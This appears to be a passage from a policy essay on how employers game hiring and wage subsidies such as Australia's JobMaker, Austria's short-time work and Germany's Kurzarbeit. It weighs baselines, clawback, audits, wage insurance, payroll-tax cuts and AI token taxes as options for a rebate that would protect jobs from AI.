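JobMaker paid an employer A$200 a week for each additional employee aged 16 to 29, and A$100 for each aged 30 to 35, for up to a year. The employee had to have been on benefits for at least 28 consecutive days in the 12 weeks before starting. According to the Australian Government's *JobMaker Hiring Credit* factsheet, the employer's headcount on the last day of each quarter had to exceed its headcount on 30 September 2020. Its payroll for the quarter also had to exceed its payroll for the same number of days up to 6 October 2020. The employer then received the weekly credits or the rise in payroll, whichever was lower.

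In the factsheet's example, a bakery has two employees and a quarterly payroll of $30,000. It hires a 25-year-old, payroll rises to $39,000, and it receives $2,629 for 92 days at $200 a week. If it had cut its other employees' hours so that payroll rose by only $1,500, it would have received $1,500. Because the payment could never exceed the increase in payroll, an employer could not profit from nominal jobs as it could under a flat payment per head.

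The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2020) gives a reason for each of the other conditions, most of which close a loophole found in at least one of the older schemes.

| JobMaker rule | Gaming it blocked | Whom it could also shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount above the level of 30 September 2020 | Replacing existing staff with subsidised ones | Firms that were still shrinking |
| Payroll above its earlier level | Cutting other people's hours to pay for the recruit | Firms that hired juniors as senior staff left |
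| An average of 20 hours a week | Tiny contracts | People who could work only a few hours |
| Nobody who had done similar work for the firm as a contractor in the previous six months | Reclassification | Contractors offered a permanent job |
| No relatives of the owners | Wages that stay in the family | Real jobs in family firms |
| A higher baseline in the second year | Replacing recruits when their 12 months ran out | Firms that grew, shrank and recovered |

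Even so, a firm could pass the headcount and payroll tests without adding any work. In the government's invented example, Titan Co hires Bella, who is 26, and stops giving shifts to Oscar, who is 53. Oscar stays on the books, so headcount rises by one. Bella's wages only replace Oscar's, so the company also raises its managing director's pay to pass the payroll test. The rules disqualified any employer that dismissed people or cut their hours with the "sole or dominant purpose" of getting the credit. Titan Co would have to repay the money with interest and could not claim for any later quarter. But officials would first have to work out why Oscar lost his shifts, which payroll records would not show.

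By 6 September 2021 the tax office had processed claims from 4,081 employers for 5,278 employees, about 1% of the original forecast, according to Australian Treasury's *JobMaker Hiring Credit* (2021). SmartCompany reports that the government had meanwhile cut its forecast from 450,000 people to 10,000, and its forecast spending from $4 billion to $93 million. JobKeeper, Australia's pandemic wage subsidy for existing staff, supported around four million employees, according to Horizon Group.

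These figures do not show which condition kept employers away. Small businesses complained during the consultation that the rules were complex, and the government replied that paying only for additional jobs required some complexity. Employers could not claim JobMaker while they were receiving JobKeeper, which ran until March 2021. They also had no official confirmation that a recruit had been on benefits until the recruit started work and could sign the declaration. The Work Opportunity credit in the United States had a similar weakness, since the people choosing between candidates rarely knew who qualified.

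The safeguards did not solve the windfall problem either. In October 2020 Treasury officials told a Senate committee that they had assumed only 10% of the subsidised jobs, about 45,000, would be additional. Jim Chalmers' opposition press release, *Hiring Credit Will Only Create 10 Per Cent of Promised Jobs*, put the cost at nearly $90,000 per additional job. The officials called their assumption conservative, so the true share may have been higher. But they were describing a scheme that already required headcount and payroll to rise, and firms that were going to expand anyway pass such tests most easily. If 10% was right, JobMaker had added about 530 jobs by September 2021.

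JobMaker wasted little money because take-up was low, but low take-up is a poor result for a scheme that aimed to bring hundreds of thousands of young people back to work.

### Where to set the baseline

JobMaker's baseline date fell a week before the government announced the credit, so employers could not lower their baseline by dismissing people. But the date was also during a recession, which favoured firms that had already cut jobs. A restaurant that had gone from 12 staff to six by then could claim for young people it hired off benefits as it recovered, while a rival that had kept all 12 could claim only once it employed more than 12.

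A human-employment rebate would have to deal with firms that are shrinking because of AI, and a rule that pays only for growth gives them nothing. The government could instead set the baseline below current employment. Suppose a firm with 100 employees could replace 40 of them with AI and save $10,000 a year on each, and the rebate is $12,000 for each job above the baseline.

- With a baseline of 50, the firm receives $600,000 for keeping everyone, which is more than the $400,000 it would save by cutting the 40 jobs. Each saved job costs the government $15,000.
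- With a baseline of 60, it receives $480,000 and still keeps everyone, at $12,000 per saved job.
- With a baseline of 70, it receives only $360,000 for keeping everyone, so it cuts all 40 jobs and the rebate saves none.

Officials should err toward a low baseline, because setting it ten jobs too low raises the cost per saved job by a quarter, while setting it ten jobs too high makes the rebate useless. The right baseline differs from firm to firm and falls as AI improves. If AI could soon replace 60 of the 100 employees at the same saving per job, a baseline of 60 would no longer save any jobs, because the firm would gain $600,000 by cutting those 60 and only $480,000 in rebates by keeping them.

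### Clawback and co-payment

The best evidence for clawback is Neumark and Grijalva's finding that credits a state could take back were among the American hiring credits that raised job growth. That growth may not be due to clawback alone, because states that write it into law may also check claims more carefully.

Clawback can deter firms that are unsure they can keep a job. Suppose a firm gets $10,000 for a job, and must repay it and pay an equal fine if the job disappears within three years. A firm that is 90% sure of keeping the job expects to gain $8,000. A firm that gives the job a 40% chance expects to lose $2,000, so it doesn't apply. The subsidy might have changed the doubtful firm's decision, but it is probably a windfall for the confident one. Under a human-employment rebate, many employers would be doubtful because they can't predict what AI will be able to do in three years.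 They would apply if there were no fine, but a firm that expected to cut the job could then use the subsidy as an interest-free loan until the government asked for the money back.

A co-payment makes the employer bear part of the wage for hours not worked. For example, an hour might cost €20 in wages and bring in €18. If the state refunds the whole wage, the firm saves €2 by sending the employee home. If the state refunds only €16, the firm loses €4 if she goes home and €2 if she works, so it has her work. The co-payment therefore keeps some productive hours out of the scheme without inspections.

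Austria's short-time work scheme charged employers nothing in 2020, when 113,771 companies put 1.25 million employees on it. Only 508 companies had used the older scheme in 2009. The Austrian Court of Audit's *COVID-19 short-time work* (2022) warned that full compensation raised the risk of windfall gains and weakened the pressure on firms and workers to look for something better. Lockdowns explain much of the difference between the two years, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the generous terms.

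A co-payment can lead firms that have run out of cash to dismiss people. It also does little to deter fraud, because an employer that claims for someone who is secretly working still collects €16 for each false hour. Under a human-employment rebate, the co-payment is the part of the wage that the government does not refund. It has to be large enough that firms won't pay people to be idle, but small enough that they won't replace their workers. In the previous section's example, no rate met both conditions.

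### What employees and tax records can reveal

British tax officials began telling employees about furlough claims in early 2021, which gave employers a reason to fear being reported. JobMaker went further by requiring each employee to sign a notice confirming their age and benefit history, which they could not give to two employers at once. An employer who invented an employee would therefore also have had to forge a signature. However, an employee whose statement was false could be jointly liable for the overpayment if the employer had reasonably relied on it, which is a heavy risk for a young person coming off benefits.

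For a rebate, notices would be a cheap way to expose invented employees and borrowed names, such as the phantom locals in Singapore. They would not catch a nominal employee who is happy to be paid to stay at home.

Matching claims to official records works well for the facts those records contain. Austria's employment service automatically compared claims with social insurance data, and the auditors found that this made payment checks systematic. But the data did not include working hours. The service asked for working-time records only in exceptional cases and made no site visits for the pandemic scheme, although false hours were among the most common subjects of fraud reports. An unsuitable formula, which the government adopted in haste, also overpaid employers by about €500 million in the scheme's first phase, without any cheating.

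Matching mainly disadvantages people and firms whose records are missing or late. JobMaker excluded employers with overdue tax returns from the previous two years unless they filed them before claiming. A wage-based rebate could use the same checks, subject to the limits of wage records described in the previous section.

### Random audits

Audits of suspicious claims recover money, but they can't show how common false claims are, as audits of a random sample can. If 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen claims are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, give or take about two percentage points. The IRS never produced such an estimate for the Employee Retention Credit, and British officials decided that random enquiries could not reveal whether furloughed staff had been working.

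Kleven and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of audits on Danish taxpayers. They found little evasion on income that employers or banks reported to the tax authority, and much more on income that people reported themselves. Audits and the threat of audits led people to report more of this income. This suggests that officials should concentrate their checks on facts for which they have no second source, such as hours or the content of a job, although these are also the most expensive to check.

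Penalties have to be large if audits are rare. If a false claim costs the employer nothing, the inequality in the first section implies that the fine, on top of repayment, has to be 19 times the claim at a detection rate of 5%, and four times at 20%. Governments rarely want to fine a café $190,000 over a $10,000 claim, especially when many errors are honest. Australia's tax office said it had stopped, recovered or prevented $1.1 billion in JobKeeper claims, but The Canberra Times reports that it declined even to seek repayment of $180 million in overpayments.

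Excluding firms from later payments, as JobMaker did, is a more practical punishment. It would work better under a permanent rebate than under a two-year scheme, because a firm would have more future payments to lose.

### Competitive awards and standing rules

Competitive awards, as in Sperling's redeployment credit, let officials turn down a firm that plainly needs no help. Workers who apply jointly with their employer can tell officials whether the new jobs exist, which payroll records do not show.

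Deciding which employers should get a subsidy takes time and staff. If 100,000 employers applied and officials spent ten hours on each, they would need about 600 people working for a year. Austria's employment service, which dealt with slightly more companies, generally did not examine whether an applicant's difficulties were temporary, although the scheme depended on that condition. Officials can also refuse employers that need the subsidy. Swiss establishments that failed to get short-time work kept fewer staff than those that succeeded, so some of the refusals probably led to dismissals.

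Worker agreement is a weak safeguard when a subsidy benefits both employers and workers. German employers need the consent of the works council or the individual employees to introduce Kurzarbeit, but many still under-declared hours during the pandemic. Current staff also don't represent people who have never been hired, who may lose most if firms stop recruiting.

Standing rules leave less to officials' judgement. *Does short-time work save jobs?* (Balleer, Gehrke and colleagues, 2016) separates two parts of short-time work in the Great Recession. The rule-based part works automatically, as falling orders make more firms eligible under existing rules. The discretionary part consists of changes governments make to the rules during a crisis. The abstract calls the rule-based part a "cost-efficient job saver" and the discretionary part "completely ineffective". An earlier version with the same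 title estimated that the rule-based part reduced swings in unemployment by 15% and in output by 7%, a large effect for the amount spent.

This is probably because firms that already know they can cut hours in a slump have less need to dismiss people when one begins, whereas a sudden loosening of the rules comes after many dismissals have been decided. This is consistent with the French evidence that a hiring credit works best as a surprise, because a firm that expects help in a slump has no reason to bring the slump forward.

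"Completely ineffective" may not hold in every crisis. Gehrke, who worked on the study, later found with Hochmuth (2021) that extra short-time work can save jobs in a deep recession. The original finding is also about changes to the rules, not how well officials judge individual applications.

Austria changed its short-time work regulation twelve times in about a year, often retroactively, and the auditors said this added to the administrative burden. A human-employment rebate would face constant pressure for similar changes, because AI keeps getting cheaper and a fixed payment would save fewer jobs each year. A formula could raise the payment automatically, but it would need a price for AI labour, which varies by task.

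### Paying workers instead of firms

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. If someone goes from $60,000 to $40,000, a scheme that covers half the gap pays her $10,000 a year for a limited time. The scheme pays her old employer nothing for keeping her, so it gives the employer no reason to inflate its headcount. It also doesn't pay her for staying in a nominal job she already holds.

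Some gaming would still be possible. A new employer could offer $38,000 instead of $40,000, knowing that the insurance would make up half the difference, or report the lower salary and pay the rest in cash. Both would be less profitable than the nominal contracts in the previous section, because the insurance covers only part of the gap and stops after a year or two.

The United States has tried wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over who lost jobs to foreign trade. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and that the programme paid for itself. It covered a narrow group, most of whom could still find jobs. If AI left few such jobs, wage insurance would have few wages to top up.

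Several 2026 proposals apply the idea to AI. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* costs a plan to protect workers from AI-driven disruption. Third Way's *An AI Disruption Plan* combines federal wage insurance with unemployment benefits that expand automatically when layoffs spike. Hertel-Fernandez's *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026) would put unions in charge of jobless benefits and retraining, partly to rebuild union membership.

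Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* finds that claims in 2026 did not rise with the unemployment rate, and it points to eligibility limits and the difficulty of enrolling. Wage insurance and ordinary unemployment benefits do little for people looking for a first job, who have no lost wage to replace.

### Aid tied to the unemployment rate

A government could also decide in advance to spend more when unemployment rises. Anthropic's policy framework takes roughly this approach, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. At around 5% unemployment, Anthropic mainly proposes investment accounts that let people own a share of AI companies, along with wage insurance and tax incentives for retaining staff. At 10%, it would add longer and more uniform unemployment insurance. If unemployment exceeded historical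 peaks, it would build new systems of redistribution.

No firm can manipulate a trigger based on the national unemployment rate. In a workforce of about 170 million, an employer that hired 1,000 people on nominal contracts would lower the rate by 0.0006 percentage points. Firms could still game the payments it triggers, so this advantage holds only if the money goes to workers or public projects. Anthropic's version also starts with retention incentives, when unemployment is low and most of the jobs they cover would be safe without them.

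The unemployment rate can also miss job losses. It counts only people who are looking for work, and in November 2026 it fell to 4% even though American employers cut jobs. Layoffs concentrated among translators or young programmers might barely change it. Casar, writing in The American Prospect, proposes an AI tax that the government would adjust until the jobs it funds keep pace with the jobs AI eliminates. He bases this on the Universal Service Fund, which makes telephone providers subsidise service for low-income households through a fee that changes every quarter. Adjusting the tax this way is faster than passing a new law, but it depends on the same kind of statistics.

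### Lower payroll taxes for everyone

A general cut in payroll tax would be hard to game. It needs no baseline, headcount or promise from the firm, and because it refunds only a small percentage of wages, a firm would lose money by putting people on nominal contracts. It would also weaken the incentive to avoid payroll tax by using contractors instead of employees.

A payroll tax cut's weakness is that it also subsidises jobs that would exist without it. If we assume that a cut of 5% of wages, or $3,000 on a $60,000 job, raises employment by 2.5%, the government forgoes $307,500 for every 100 existing jobs to gain 2.5 new ones, or $123,000 per new job. A large cut would also require replacement revenue, since payroll taxes provide about 36% of federal revenue according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026) in *The future of tax policy*. They would shift the tax burden from labour to consumption.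 (Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's economic advisory council; according to the article, the company had no input.)

Evidence from Norway suggests that labour costs affect how much firms automate. Ku, Schönberg and Schreiner (2026), in *Taxing Labor*, studied an EU-mandated reform that raised payroll taxes more for some firms than for others. Firms facing larger increases cut employment sharply, spent more on research and adopted more automation. They became more productive, but a smaller share of their income went to workers. This counts against the view that workers simply absorb payroll taxes through lower pay.

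Norway unexpectedly reversed the increase three years later, but the effects persisted. Firms that had bought new machines and reorganised their work apparently saw no reason to go back. A payroll tax cut may therefore do more to prevent automation than to undo it, and would do little to bring back jobs already lost.

The same evidence suggests a risk with temporary rebates. When a rebate ends, labour becomes more expensive, much as it did in Norway. If firms respond by automating, bringing the rebate back might not restore the jobs. The Norwegian firms faced a modest change in cost and used the technology of their time, so firms could respond quite differently to a large rebate and to AI.

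### Taxing AI use and checking the count

A tax on AI use would not pay firms for jobs, so they would gain nothing from nominal employees. But tax officials would have to find out how much AI a company sold or used. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing tokens at a percentage of what the customer pays. They recognise that a provider could cheat by overcharging its customers while under-reporting tokens to the authorities. Token counts are hard to check from outside, because the same text can have several valid counts and many models also generate reasoning that the customer never sees.

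Their answer is an audit in three stages:

1. The cloud company that runs the model compares the reported tokens with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, officials charge a norm rate based on the average use of that type of model, an idea they borrow from Norway's taxation of oil.
3. If that fails too, an independent auditor examines the model and how it generates text.

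Irwin and colleagues say that the first two stages are still unsolved research problems, so for now every audit would have to go to the third stage. AI companies would probably resist that to protect their trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues still rate the token tax high for auditability, the same as payroll tax reform. That seems generous, given that payroll taxes already have a working system of records.

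The norm rate would also give companies a number to aim for. Officials would apply it when reported use fell below a threshold, so a provider whose model used 3,000 tokens per request could report just over 1,000 if that were the threshold. French firms did something similar when they declared 49 employees. Irwin and colleagues would also protect small firms by exempting AI companies with revenue below a set limit. That could tempt larger companies to split up, as the British mini-umbrella companies did.

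A company that runs an open model on its own computers would have no outside provider to count its tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest monitoring the hardware and keeping an international register of advanced chips. They acknowledge that officials would still need to find out which companies were using AI in place of workers. The same problem makes a human-employment rebate difficult.

Even a perfectly enforced token tax might not protect many jobs. Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would tax only final consumption, such as a personal chatbot subscription, and exempt AI that businesses use in production. This avoids taxing the same output several times and keeps investment cheap, but it also exempts much of the AI that replaces employees, such as a system that processes a company's invoices. Extending the tax to business use would help only if the rate were high. A 10% tax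 would raise the cost of a $20,000-a-year AI system to $22,000, still far below the $80,000 cost of the employee it replaces.
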